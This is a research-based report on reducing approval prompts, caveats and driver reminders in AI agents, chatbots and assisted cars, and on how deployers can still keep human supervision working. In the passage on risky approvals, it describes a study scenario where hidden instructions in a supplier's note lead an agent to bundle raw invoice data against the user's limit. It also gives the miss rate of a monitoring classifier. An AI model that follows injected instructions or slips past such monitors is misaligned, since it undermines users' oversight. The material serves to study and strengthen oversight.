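First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. On questions the AI got wrong, they reversed nearly half the drop in accuracy that its answers had caused. General hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. Hedging also made people less accurate when the AI was right. In the group with general hedges, people answered correctly 94.8% of the time when the AI was right and sounded sure, but 83.1% when it was right and hedged. Microsoft presents first-person uncertainty to product designers as a way to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and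 need testing with real users.

Exact wording seems to matter a lot. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Kim's participants agreed with 73% of the answers that included a first-person hedge, but those answers came with an explanation and links, which may have offset the hedge.

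A hedge is most useful on answers that are likely to be wrong, and models have some of the information needed to put it there. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer, with readers' estimates of whether the answer was correct. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, a measure known as the AUC. Readers' confidence was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a deployer that cuts caveats and also lengthens answers raises trust in two ways.

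When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, readers judged more accurately whether the answers were correct. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, though. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but had no way to find the right one, which is a good reason to pair statements of uncertainty with a referral.

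### Experiments with general disclaimers

General disclaimers have worked much less well. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments with AI-generated scientific texts. A basic disclaimer made no difference, but disclaimers about either the AI's strengths or its limitations made the text more credible. A few of the 52 people surveyed in Todkar's *The Transparency Trap* (2026) likewise took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty.

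Fuller warnings can lower trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that telling people about the risks of using chatbots for health information reduced their trust on every measure, including their willingness to follow the advice. It didn't make them more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot, though their confidence was already high. A general drop in trust does little to help users identify which answers to check.

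In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 chatbot answers to common health problems. The share who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer and from 41% to about 88% for answers without one. The answers also differed in accuracy, wording and medical problem, so these ranges can't isolate the disclaimer's effect. People tended to rate the chatbot as confident even when its wording was tentative, so they may not recognize a word like "probably" as a caveat.

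However, Reis and colleagues cite an experiment with voice assistants in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional.

### What users conclude when a caveat disappears

There is good evidence that a clear statement of uncertainty changes behaviour, and mixed evidence that general disclaimers do. There is hardly any direct evidence that users draw a conclusion when caveats disappear. Sharma and colleagues warn that missing disclaimers may lead users to overestimate an answer's reliability, but their study tested models without users, so it can't show what users concluded. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher quoted by MIT Media Lab, warns that missing disclaimers can lead people to trust health content too easily.

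Kim's experiment partially tests whether a missing hedge reassures people, because two groups saw some answers with hedges and others without. If it does, these groups should have accepted unhedged wrong answers more often than the group that never saw a hedge. When the AI was wrong and gave no hedge, the general-hedge group answered correctly about as often as the group without hedges (32.8% vs. 33.0%), and the first-person group did better (43.6%). On unhedged right answers, both groups were correct slightly more often than the group without hedges, as they would be if a missing hedge reassured them. These results are mixed, and Kim and colleagues didn't test the comparisons.

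One participant described the inference, though this is evidence of only one person's reasoning: "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that records of real conversations don't help much either, because they show what users typed next but little of what they believed.

The inference is more plausible for some caveats than for others. A chatbot that hedges one answer in twenty creates the same contrast as warnings on some headlines but not others. If a company removes "I'm not a doctor" from every answer, users have no answers with the disclaimer to compare, and those who never read it are unlikely to miss it. Dropping a general disclaimer may therefore mislead fewer people than critics fear. Supporters of specific caveats seldom mention the risk that users will trust answers without them too much.

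### The argument over having fewer

Deployers that want fewer caveats can argue that the answers have improved. If a chatbot is right 97% of the time, a caveat on every answer prompts 97 unnecessary checks per 100 answers. But users can't easily spot the three wrong answers. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, 36% of people agreed that a chatbot's advice was accurate when it attributed a headache with visual disturbance to eye strain or dehydration, an answer the researchers had classed as inaccurate. Better average accuracy is a reason to stop putting a caveat on every answer, but it doesn't help users who get a wrong one.

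Those who favor dropping caveats can also argue that nobody reads boilerplate, and the experiments mostly support them. A company may want to keep the caveat for legal protection, but a notice in a fixed place on the screen could provide that without adding a line to every answer.

A third argument is that caveats put patients off useful answers. Kim found that people did worse when the AI hedged a right answer. But Kim's hedges appeared at random, so they fell on right answers as often as on wrong ones. A chatbot that hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong would put fewer people off useful answers. Reis and colleagues also point out that cautious referrals could lead to unnecessary appointments. They cite a survey in which people without regular primary care were especially likely to ask chatbots for medical advice, and telling these people to see their doctor is not much use.

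Critics of dropping caveats have their best evidence on referrals. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* tested 40 answers from each of four chatbots. Reviewers found a safety concern in 15% of ChatGPT's answers and 62.5% of Gemini's. Of the 56 answers that raised a concern across all four chatbots, 38 failed to refer the patient for an examination or further assessment that the case required. A deployer could fairly reply that these are mostly errors in the advice and have little to do with caveats. An editor shortening answers should therefore keep necessary referrals as part of the advice.

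### Deciding which caveats to keep

A deployer can make the decision in five steps.

1. Take a sample of real answers and record every caveat in each one, by kind and by topic. Recording only the strongest caveat, as Reis and colleagues did, would hide general disclaimers behind referrals.
2. Have clinicians mark which users need to see someone, and how soon. Keep those referrals and name the right person. For minor complaints, replace "see a doctor" with a condition, such as "if it hasn't improved in a week".
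3. Check whether hedged answers are wrong more often than the rest. If they aren't, the hedge is noise. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation between DeepSeek R1's disclaimers and its share of potentially harmful answers.
4. Rewrite the useful hedges so that they give the reason for the doubt and the fact or person that would settle it.
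5. Move the general limit out of individual answers to one fixed place, unless a trial shows that people check less without it.

The fourth and fifth steps replace a general caveat on every answer with a specific one on a few. To see what this might achieve, take 10,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong, and put a specific caveat on the 500 that the model is least sure of (5%). With an AUC of 0.78, the best that Steyvers and colleagues measured, those 500 would include about 80 of the 300 wrong answers. (This assumes that the model's confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers.)

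The share of wrong answers that users check is then

r × f + (1 − r) × q,

where r is the share of wrong answers that carry the caveat, f is how often users check an answer with the caveat, and q is how often they check one without it. Kim's participants said they had done their own internet search for 34% of answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of the unhedged answers in the same group. The example uses those two rates for f and q. The other rates below are invented, including a generous one-point gain from the general caveat.

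| Caveat | Checked with caveat | Checked without | Total checks | Wrong answers checked (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23% | 2,300 | 69 |
| General, on all 10,000 | 24% | | 2,400 | 72 |
| Specific, on 500 | 34% | 23% | 2,355 | 78 |
| Specific, and its absence reassures | 34% | 20% | 2,070 | 71 |
| Specific, with a clear next step, and its absence reassures | 60% | 20% | 2,200 | 92 |

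The specific caveat leads to slightly fewer checks than the general one and does better by only six wrong answers in 300. That advantage disappears if its absence makes people three percentage points less likely to check the other answers. A caveat that gets 60% of people to check would more than make up for that loss, so the reason and the next step are worth the extra words.

Even then, 220 wrong answers have no caveat, because the model's confidence in them was fairly high, and users would check only 44 of those. If a confident mistake on some topic could do serious harm, as with drug interactions, the deployer should attach a referral to every answer on that topic.

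## Telling users what they must still check

After deciding which prompts, reminders or caveats to cut, a deployer has to explain the cuts to the people who will supervise without them. A complete notice covers what the system no longer asks, why, what does the checking now, what that check misses, what the user must still review and when, who is responsible for errors, and how to restore the prompts.

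### A notice for a coding agent

This notice is for a fictional coding agent that is moving to automatic review. The notice uses the error rate of Claude Code's classifier, which missed 17% of real cases of overreach.

> **Your agent will ask for approval less often.** It now runs most commands without asking you, but still asks before it sends a message, changes a live system or deletes anything you can't restore. We made this change because people approved nearly every request, often without reading it. The agent makes as many mistakes as before. A second model now reads most commands before they run and blocks those that look harmful or that you didn't ask for. In our tests, it let through about one in six actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It doesn't check whether the code works, and nothing checks edits to files inside your project. Before you merge or share the work, you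 still need to read the list of changed files and the list of commands that reached outside the project. You are responsible for what you merge, send or deploy, and your employer's rules still apply. We are responsible for the second model. If it lets a harmful command through, you can press "Report" and we will reply within two working days. You can get the old prompts back by choosing "Ask every time" in Settings, under Permissions.

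Line 1 lists the prompts that remain, because a user who thinks all prompts were a nuisance will click through the remaining ones too. Line 2 rules out the most natural guess, that the agent has improved. The second sentence of line 2 has to be true, so a deployer can use it only if it has measured the error rate.

Lines 3 and 4 are for users who correctly guess that something else is checking but overestimate it. They may assume that the second model reads everything or judges the quality of the code. Line 4 gives a number because "may make mistakes" could describe a model that misses one action in six or one in a million.

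Line 5 ties the user's remaining duty to the merge, which is often the last point at which a mistake is easy to fix. A user told only to "review the agent's work" can always put it off. Line 6 keeps users from wrongly concluding that responsibility has moved to the maker, or that their employer now permits whatever the agent no longer asks about. It also includes a commitment from the maker. Line 7 is for careful readers of prompts, who might otherwise think that the old behaviour is gone.

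Anthropic gave Claude Code's users most of this information, but never all in one place.

### A notice for a car

A driver will read much less than a programmer, so the notice for a Level 2 car with fewer reminders has to be short.

> You'll see fewer reminders to hold the wheel, because the car now uses a camera to check that you are watching the road. The camera can't tell whether you are concentrating, and it doesn't look for hazards. Watch the road for the whole trip, and take over as soon as something looks wrong, without waiting for an alert. You are still the driver, with a driver's legal duties. To get earlier reminders, open Driver Monitoring and choose "Early".

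The first sentence stops drivers from concluding that the car now drives better. The second is for drivers who assume that a screen without alerts means all is well. "Without waiting for an alert" corrects the belief that the car will alert them in time to take over, as a Level 3 car would. The fourth sentence can't settle who pays after a crash, since a court may also hold the manufacturer liable, but it makes clear that drivers are still responsible.

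This wording is honest only if a better sensor replaced the old one. If the maker lets drivers look away for longer only because owners disliked the reminders, it has to give that reason in the first sentence. If it would be embarrassed to print that reason, it should probably reconsider the change.

### Where to put the message

A deployer can use several places at once, and they suit different parts of the message.

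| Place | Whom it reaches | What to put there | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | Existing users, on the day of the change | All seven items | People are in the middle of something else, and then it is gone |
| Onboarding | New users, before first use | What checks the work, what it misses, and the user's own task | They have no experience to connect it with, and forget |
| Permanent mode indicator | Anyone who looks | The current mode and a link to the rest | A few words mean little to people who never learned them |
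| Message at the risky moment | The person about to decide | The action, its consequence and the user's own instructions | It has to stay rare, and the system has to recognise the risk |
| Summary after the task | The person who comes back to the work | What ran without approval, with anything irreversible first | It comes too late to prevent harm |

A one-time notice, used alone, is the weakest way to tell users what they must still check. In the headline experiments, more than a third of participants believed unstamped headlines had been verified, despite instructions to the contrary.

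Mode indicators work better when somebody has explained them. In a study that IIHS reported in 2019, 80 people watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes with Level 2 assistance, half of them after a short lesson on the dashboard icons. Most people without the lesson struggled to tell when the steering assistance was inactive. Many with the lesson could tell, but they often couldn't explain why it was inactive. The word "auto" in an agent's status bar probably helps even less if the user has never learned what it covers.

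The most detailed evidence is about the moment when a user must decide whether to approve a risky action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or deny actions that an agent proposed. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who sees only the last step.

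Each volunteer used one of four prompts for twelve decisions, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
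| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more of the relevant facts, including the limit the user had set. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 actions with each prompt.

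Half the actions were unsafe, far more than a real user would meet, which may have kept the volunteers alert. Each group had only 20 people. Still, the study supports putting the user's own instructions beside a rare, serious request. "Send report.csv to the auditor?" gives the user very little to check, but "You said summary totals only, and this file contains the raw invoice rows" shows them what is wrong.

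Summaries shown after a task can give users false confidence. Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment in which an interface that helped people find errors in an agent's records faster also gave them more false confidence. A summary should therefore show which items nobody has checked, because users can mistake a tidy list of completed steps for evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Does training last?

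Driver training improves understanding. Yannick Forster and colleagues, in *User Education in Automated Driving* (2019), gave 24 people an owner's manual, an interactive tutorial or only generic information before they used an automated car in a simulator. The manual and the tutorial both led to better understanding and handling of the controls than the generic information did. Each group had about eight people, too few to show whether the manual or the tutorial is better. The participants given the manual also had to read it, which many owners never do.

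Drivers who know a system's limits may still fail to act on them. Anika Boelhouwer and colleagues, in *Should I Take Over?* (2019), found that written information about a partially automated car did not help people in a simulator decide correctly when to take over. Reading that a car has trouble with faded lane markings is much easier than noticing a faded marking and connecting it with what you read.

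Experience doesn't replace training. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety and the University of Iowa followed drivers through their first six months with adaptive cruise control. The drivers' understanding improved with practice but stayed below that of people who had received short, thorough training. A few ended up confident but wrong about hazards the system couldn't handle.

There is little evidence on how long the effects of driver training last. The best evidence is the small study described earlier, in which drivers gradually forgot limitations they had learned about but never met on the road. In a larger experiment on computer security, Benjamin Reinheimer and colleagues (2020) trained employees of a German public body to recognise fraudulent emails. The employees were still better at it after four months, but no longer measurably better after six. Reminders restored the skill, and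 a video and interactive examples worked best.

The six-month figure for email shouldn't be applied to driving. But supervisors of AI systems have the same difficulty, because rare failures give them little practice. A deployer could repeat a short lesson every few months and after any update that changes the user's job. The lesson could cover failures that users are unlikely to have seen themselves.

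### The Dutch tutorial and quiz

In Europe, Tesla drivers must complete a tutorial in the car before they can switch on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved on 10 April 2026. Stumpf reports in *Tesla Drivers Must Pass A Quiz To Enable FSD In Europe* that the tutorial explains the controls and how to tell when the system is active, and ends with two questions. In the first, the driver picks the image in which the system is active. The second is "Are you responsible for safe vehicle operation while FSD (Supervised) is active?"

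The first question is useful because many people in the IIHS study couldn't tell whether the steering assistance was on. The second is too easy because anyone can guess the expected answer. Drivers who know that answer can still overestimate the car, as the AutonoDrive group did. Tesla's quiz doesn't ask what the car might miss.

The quiz does show that the driver has seen the rule once. It also gives Tesla a record that the driver accepted responsibility, which may help the company after a crash more than it helps the driver avoid one.

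RDW's own account of the approval focuses on driver monitoring. It explains that the car checks where the driver is looking and whether they could grab the wheel at once, though they don't have to hold it. A driver who is repeatedly inattentive temporarily loses access to the system. The account doesn't mention the tutorial, and neither does *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which RDW published after a debate in the Dutch parliament in June. *Explanation* describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and says it has increased Tesla's reporting from once a year to once a month.

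By then, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system available "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. This suggests that the system doesn't fail often, but the distance is too short for drawing many conclusions about deaths. At five deaths per billion kilometres, roughly the rate in a safe European country, there would be about 0.1 deaths in 24 million kilometres whoever was driving. RDW's figures are also no evidence that the tutorial works, because every driver had to take it, so there is no comparison group.

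### What UN Regulation 171 requires

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the UN commission that oversees vehicle standards, sets the international rules for Level 2 systems. While the car is moving, the system must show the driver whether it is active, which manoeuvre is under way, what the driver has to do, and whether it has failed or is reaching one of its limits. Warnings must guide the driver to the required action.

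Manufacturers must also provide free information in language a non-technical reader can understand. It must cover the driver's responsibilities, the system's capabilities and limits, how to override the system, how it detects a disengaged driver, and what its messages mean. Manufacturers may not mislead customers about the level of automation.

These duties cover several items in the change notice, but they concern a finished system. The section on driver information doesn't require a maker to explain what an update changed or why, or to give drivers a test. Stumpf presents the quiz as a way to meet the regulation, but Tesla's quiz goes further than the regulation requires. UNECE concedes in the introduction that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers review and understand the materials. It also concedes that monitoring systems cannot directly assess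 whether a driver's mind is on the road, which is why the car notice above includes that limit.

Under the original text of UN R171, a driver whose hands have left the wheel counts as disengaged. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists later amendments, since adopted, that let some systems start manoeuvres themselves and skip the request to put hands on the wheel. Tesla's system also departs from the established rules in other ways, so RDW used an EU procedure for new technology. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, explains that an applicant must show the technology is at least as safe as the current requirements would make it.

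### How far European approval has got

RDW's approval was valid only in the Netherlands at first, but other countries could recognise it before an EU-wide vote. Traficom examined the approval for months. In June, Traficom said that users needed more information before approval, because the system would bring safety benefits only if people understood how it works. Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026).

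By early December, nearly a dozen countries had followed the Netherlands, and the EU vote was set for 15 December. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that Tesla needs the support of 15 member states that together represent at least 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would invalidate the national approvals. France, once among the strongest critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour.

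Besides renaming the system, Tesla had tightened driver monitoring under pressure from France, Germany and others, and reduced how far drivers could let the car exceed the speed limit, from 50% to 10%. RDW says the new name will appear on the car's display, in the manual and in all other information for drivers.

Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found that Tesla had repeatedly tried to make the Dutch review less intensive. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that Tesla's studies could not support its claim to prevent fatal crashes. RDW replied that it assesses every manufacturer independently and that contact with the manufacturer is routine.

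### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act also requires companies to provide information and supervision, but the three articles that matter most here apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, which include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. A "provider" under the Act is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. In the table below, "deployers" has the Act's narrower meaning of professional users only.

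| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Providers | Clear instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and measures for human oversight |
| 14 | Providers | A design that people can oversee effectively, so that they can understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, override its output and stop it |
| 26 | Deployers | Following the instructions, assigning oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, monitoring the system, and keeping its logs for at least six months |

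Suppose a provider of software that ranks job applicants decides that recruiters no longer have to confirm each rejection. The confirmation was part of the human oversight, so the provider has to revise the instructions and make sure recruiters can still oversee the system by other means. The employer then has to give someone the time and authority to oversee it.

The articles were due to apply to such uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. The 2026 amendments postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so as of December 2026 none of the three articles applies yet.

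Even then, they will not cover most of the users in the cases above. The Act leaves cars to vehicle law, although future vehicle rules must take the Act's requirements into account. An ordinary coding agent isn't high-risk, and neither is a general chatbot unless its maker intends it for a high-risk use such as regulated medical diagnosis. Someone using an agent for a private project is not a deployer under the Act, so has no duties under Article 26. For these products, a deployer would have to adopt the same standard voluntarily.

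### The moral crumple zone

There is a serious objection to all such notices. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the human in an automated system can protect the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and the system and its maker largely escape it. In her account, this can happen without anyone planning it, simply because control has moved to the machine faster than ideas about responsibility have.

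One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled an aircraft they suddenly had to fly by hand. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, but Elish pointed out that automation had also left pilots with less practice at the skills they needed.

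Blame fell in a similar way after an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. American investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also reduced its test crews from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez wasn't blameless, because she had been looking at a phone. But the company had designed a job in which one person had to stay alert for hours while almost nothing happened.

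By this argument, telling users "you are responsible" in a change notice may protect the maker more than it helps the user. The maker can use the notice as evidence that the user knew they were responsible, and has less reason to make supervision workable. The same criticism applies to the easy Dutch quiz question.

Deployers have a good reason to keep telling users that supervision is their job, because somebody has to supervise these systems and users who don't know the job is theirs are worse off than those who do. But Elish's objection still applies to people who know their duty and have no realistic way to fulfil it, so every notice must assign a duty that a person can perform. Users must be able to see the problem, recognise it, and reach the controls in time, and to keep this up for as long as the system runs.

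Traficom applied much the same test to Tesla. It called the driver's monitoring and intervention the system's main means of managing risk, then asked whether Finnish drivers could do it. Tesla's manual warns of sudden, unexpected manoeuvres, and drivers may have to act before the car prompts them. A driver with hands off the wheel must first take hold of it, perhaps while it is turning. At 100 km/h, the car travels 28 metres in each extra second. None of the changes Tesla made for the EU vote, as Claims Journal lists them, requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

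In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a Brussels campaign group, asked RDW to publish evidence on how hands-off driving affects reaction times, and how the review had assessed overreliance over days, weeks and months. It noted that American investigators had just found that overreliance contributed to two fatal crashes. A notice can't solve that problem, because a driver who understands it perfectly may still stop paying attention after an hour.

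The same test rules out some common instructions to users of agents and chatbots. If an agent runs fifty commands an hour and a proper review takes 33 seconds, as it did with Hossain's best prompt, reviewing them all would take about 28 minutes of every hour. A company that asks for this should expect few people to do it.

| Duty as companies often write it | What makes it impracticable | A version people can perform |
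|---|---|---|
| "Review all the agent's actions" | There are too many, and most look alike | Read the changed files and outside commands before merging |
| "Check the chatbot's answer for accuracy" | The user asked because they didn't know | Ask a pharmacist before combining these two drugs |
| "Be ready to take over at any moment" | Attention fades on long, uneventful trips | Watch the road, in a car that detects lapses quickly and limits where and how long it assists |

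In the last row, part of the work falls to the maker, because staying alert for an hour with nothing to do is hard however the instruction is worded. If most users can't perform even the revised duty, the deployer should keep the prompt, restrict what the system does, or take responsibility for that part of the task.

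## Testing whether users understood, and responding when they did not

To find out what users believe and which errors they catch, a deployer has to test them before it cuts prompts and again afterwards. Counting the people who received a notice doesn't show whether it worked. The completion rate of Tesla's Autopilot recall, for example, counted only updated cars.

### Questions about particular situations

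It is better to describe a situation and ask users what they may do than to ask whether they are responsible, which would repeat the weakness of Tesla's quiz. The following questions might suit the fictional coding agent whose change notice appears above.

1. The agent is running the project's tests. May you leave while it does this? (Yes.)
2. The agent has edited twelve files and reports that it has finished. May you merge them without opening the list of changes? (No.)
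3. The agent has uploaded a file to a shared server without asking. Who or what checked the upload? (A second model, which lets some mistakes through.)
4. Who has checked that the new code works? (Nobody yet.)
5. The agent is about to email a client. Will it ask you first? (Yes.)

The right answer to some questions must be permissive, or a user who always picks the cautious answer will get full marks. The deployer should count the two kinds of mistake separately. A user who wrongly thinks they must stay wastes time, while one who wrongly thinks they may leave has inferred permission. An "I don't know" option keeps guesses out of both counts.

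### A task with planted errors

People who answer correctly may still miss things, so the other half of the test gives them a task to supervise. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. For instance, one piece of billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

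The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). They did some checking in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those it was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant. A deployer should therefore record whether each user looked, whether they looked in the right place, and whether they understood what they saw.

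The planted errors must be harmless, like the commands in Anthropic's experiment, which never ran even when testers approved them. They should also be in places the notice tells users to check, because otherwise the test measures whether users make checks that nobody asked them to make.

The test task should contain few errors, with plenty of correct work between them. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* notes that people miss rare targets more often than frequent ones, so a task full of errors will make users look better at catching them than they are. An obvious early error may have the same effect. In Dissanayake's study, programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

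The deployer should also count objections to correct work. *Beyond detection rate* explains that a detection rate alone doesn't show how readily people respond, and a user who objects to everything will catch every planted error. Users should do the task before they answer the questions, because someone who has just been asked who is checking the work will probably start checking it.

### Why trust ratings won't do

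Asking users how confident they are, how far they trust the system or whether they feel in control is a poor substitute for testing them, though much easier, because people who miss errors tend to feel fine. Dissanayake's programmers rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, and their confidence barely changed after they saw their first-round results. Yan's experiment showed that users' reports of feeling in control are no better a guide.

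*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) argues for measuring trust and reliance separately because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), for example, doubted AI's competence but still relied on it heavily. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in the AI's competence was the only dimension of trust that predicted whether people followed the AI, and it did so weakly (a standardised coefficient of 0.21).

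*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) points out that a high or low trust score can't establish good judgment, which depends on whether the user's action matches the risk of the task. A high score may be reasonable for an agent that edits a draft but reckless for one that edits a live database, so a better trust questionnaire wouldn't solve the problem.

Changes in a person's rating of their own thoroughness were somewhat informative, but differences between people's ratings were not. Sixteen programmers caught only one of two silent defects, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points (out of 5) more thorough on the one they caught. A deployer could ask the same user several times and look for a drop, but it would learn very little from an average score across users.

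### Three groups

The deployer needs to assign existing users at random to three groups and give them all the same agent and task. A before-and-after comparison can't isolate what users inferred, because a model update, a busy month or practice with the questions could also change the results.

- **Old prompts.** Nothing changes.
- **Fewer prompts, no explanation.** The prompts disappear without comment.
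- **Fewer prompts with a notice.** The notice gives the reason and states the remaining duty.

All three groups answer matching sets of questions before and after the change. The first two groups differ only in whether the prompts stop, so a difference in their beliefs shows what users inferred from the missing prompts. The second and third groups differ only in the notice.

Planted errors need more careful placement. If an error is in a command that still triggers a prompt for the first group, that group gets an extra chance to stop it, and the comparison can't separate the effect of losing the prompt from the effect of inferring permission. At least one error should therefore appear where no group gets a prompt, such as in the final list of changed files. Even then, the group with the old prompts will have seen more of the agent's work, so the study also needs the questions about belief.

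| Users who wrongly think they may stop checking | Planted errors caught | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| More with fewer prompts; back to the old level with the notice | Fewer, then back to the old level | Users inferred permission, and the notice corrected them |
| More with fewer prompts, notice or not | Fewer in both groups | Users inferred permission, and didn't read, understand or believe the notice |
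| More with fewer prompts; back to the old level with the notice | Fewer in both groups | The notice taught the duty, but users didn't or couldn't perform it |
| Equally few in all groups | Fewer in both groups without the old prompts | The prompts had shown users something useful or kept them at the screen |
| Equally few in all groups | As many or more without the old prompts | The old prompts added little |
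| Many in all groups | Few in all groups | The misunderstanding is older than the change |

In the first two rows, it is worth checking whether the same people gave the wrong answers and missed the errors. If not, something other than misunderstanding probably explains the misses.

The third group gets both the reason and the stated duty, so separating their effects would take a fourth group. People who joined after the change also need their own test.

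### How many users the test needs

Suppose each group has 200 users. With the old prompts, 60 of them (30%) wrongly believe that they may stop checking, and with fewer prompts and no explanation, 84 do (42%). The difference is 12 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 200) = 0.048,

and the 95% interval is 12 ± 1.96 × 4.8, or from about 3 to 21 points. The missing prompts probably misled some people, but the test can't tell whether they misled one user in thirty or one in five. Without the first group, the deployer might have blamed the change for all 42%.

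If 66 users (33%) in the notice group have the same wrong belief, the notice seems to have removed most of the harm, but the interval for its 9-point benefit runs from just below zero to 18 points. A test of this size can reveal a serious problem but can't show that a notice works as well as the old prompts did. Even if the rate were 30% in both groups, the interval for the difference would run from 9 points below zero to 9 points above.

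Detecting a small difference takes many more people. The usual formula for the number in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 30% and 35%, n is about 1,370, so three groups need around 4,100 users. That is expensive for a laboratory but easy for a company whose product has a million users, at least for the questions.

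### What to measure in live use

After release, the deployer can watch its logs for signs of trouble.

| Measure | Why it looks useful | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Plans opened | Users see what the agent intends | Opening a plan isn't reading it, and the agent may depart from it |
| Changes inspected before merging | This is the remaining duty itself | Some people scroll to reach the button, and others review in a program the deployer can't see |
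| Interruptions per action | Users are watching and stepping in | A fall can mean fewer mistakes or less watching |
| Time to step in after an error | Quick users are alert | It leaves out people who never noticed, so the average improves if the slowest stop noticing at all |

Keyboard activity can be a misleading measure of supervision. In Dissanayake's study, programmers who fixed a silent defect spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but they typed for a smaller share of that time. They may have been reading or thinking. Treating a pause in typing as a sign that the user is absent would underrate some of the best supervisors. Eye-tracking didn't reliably distinguish the two groups either.

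The word "interruption" needs a definition because it can mean that the agent stopped to ask the user or that the user stopped the agent. The coding tool Cursor's *Auto review* uses the first meaning when it reports that about 7% of chats in Cursor's automatic-review mode include at least one interruption. Anthropic's rate for Claude Code uses the second. Anthropic interpreted its rate as a sign of more active monitoring, while The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

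Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking at measures together. Attention may be fading if review time falls while the approval rate stays constant, or if review time doesn't rise when the agent's work gets more complex. They also propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in live work. A missed canary would trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Canaries provide the most direct live evidence available. The software must remove the error before it can do harm, and users should know that such tests happen.

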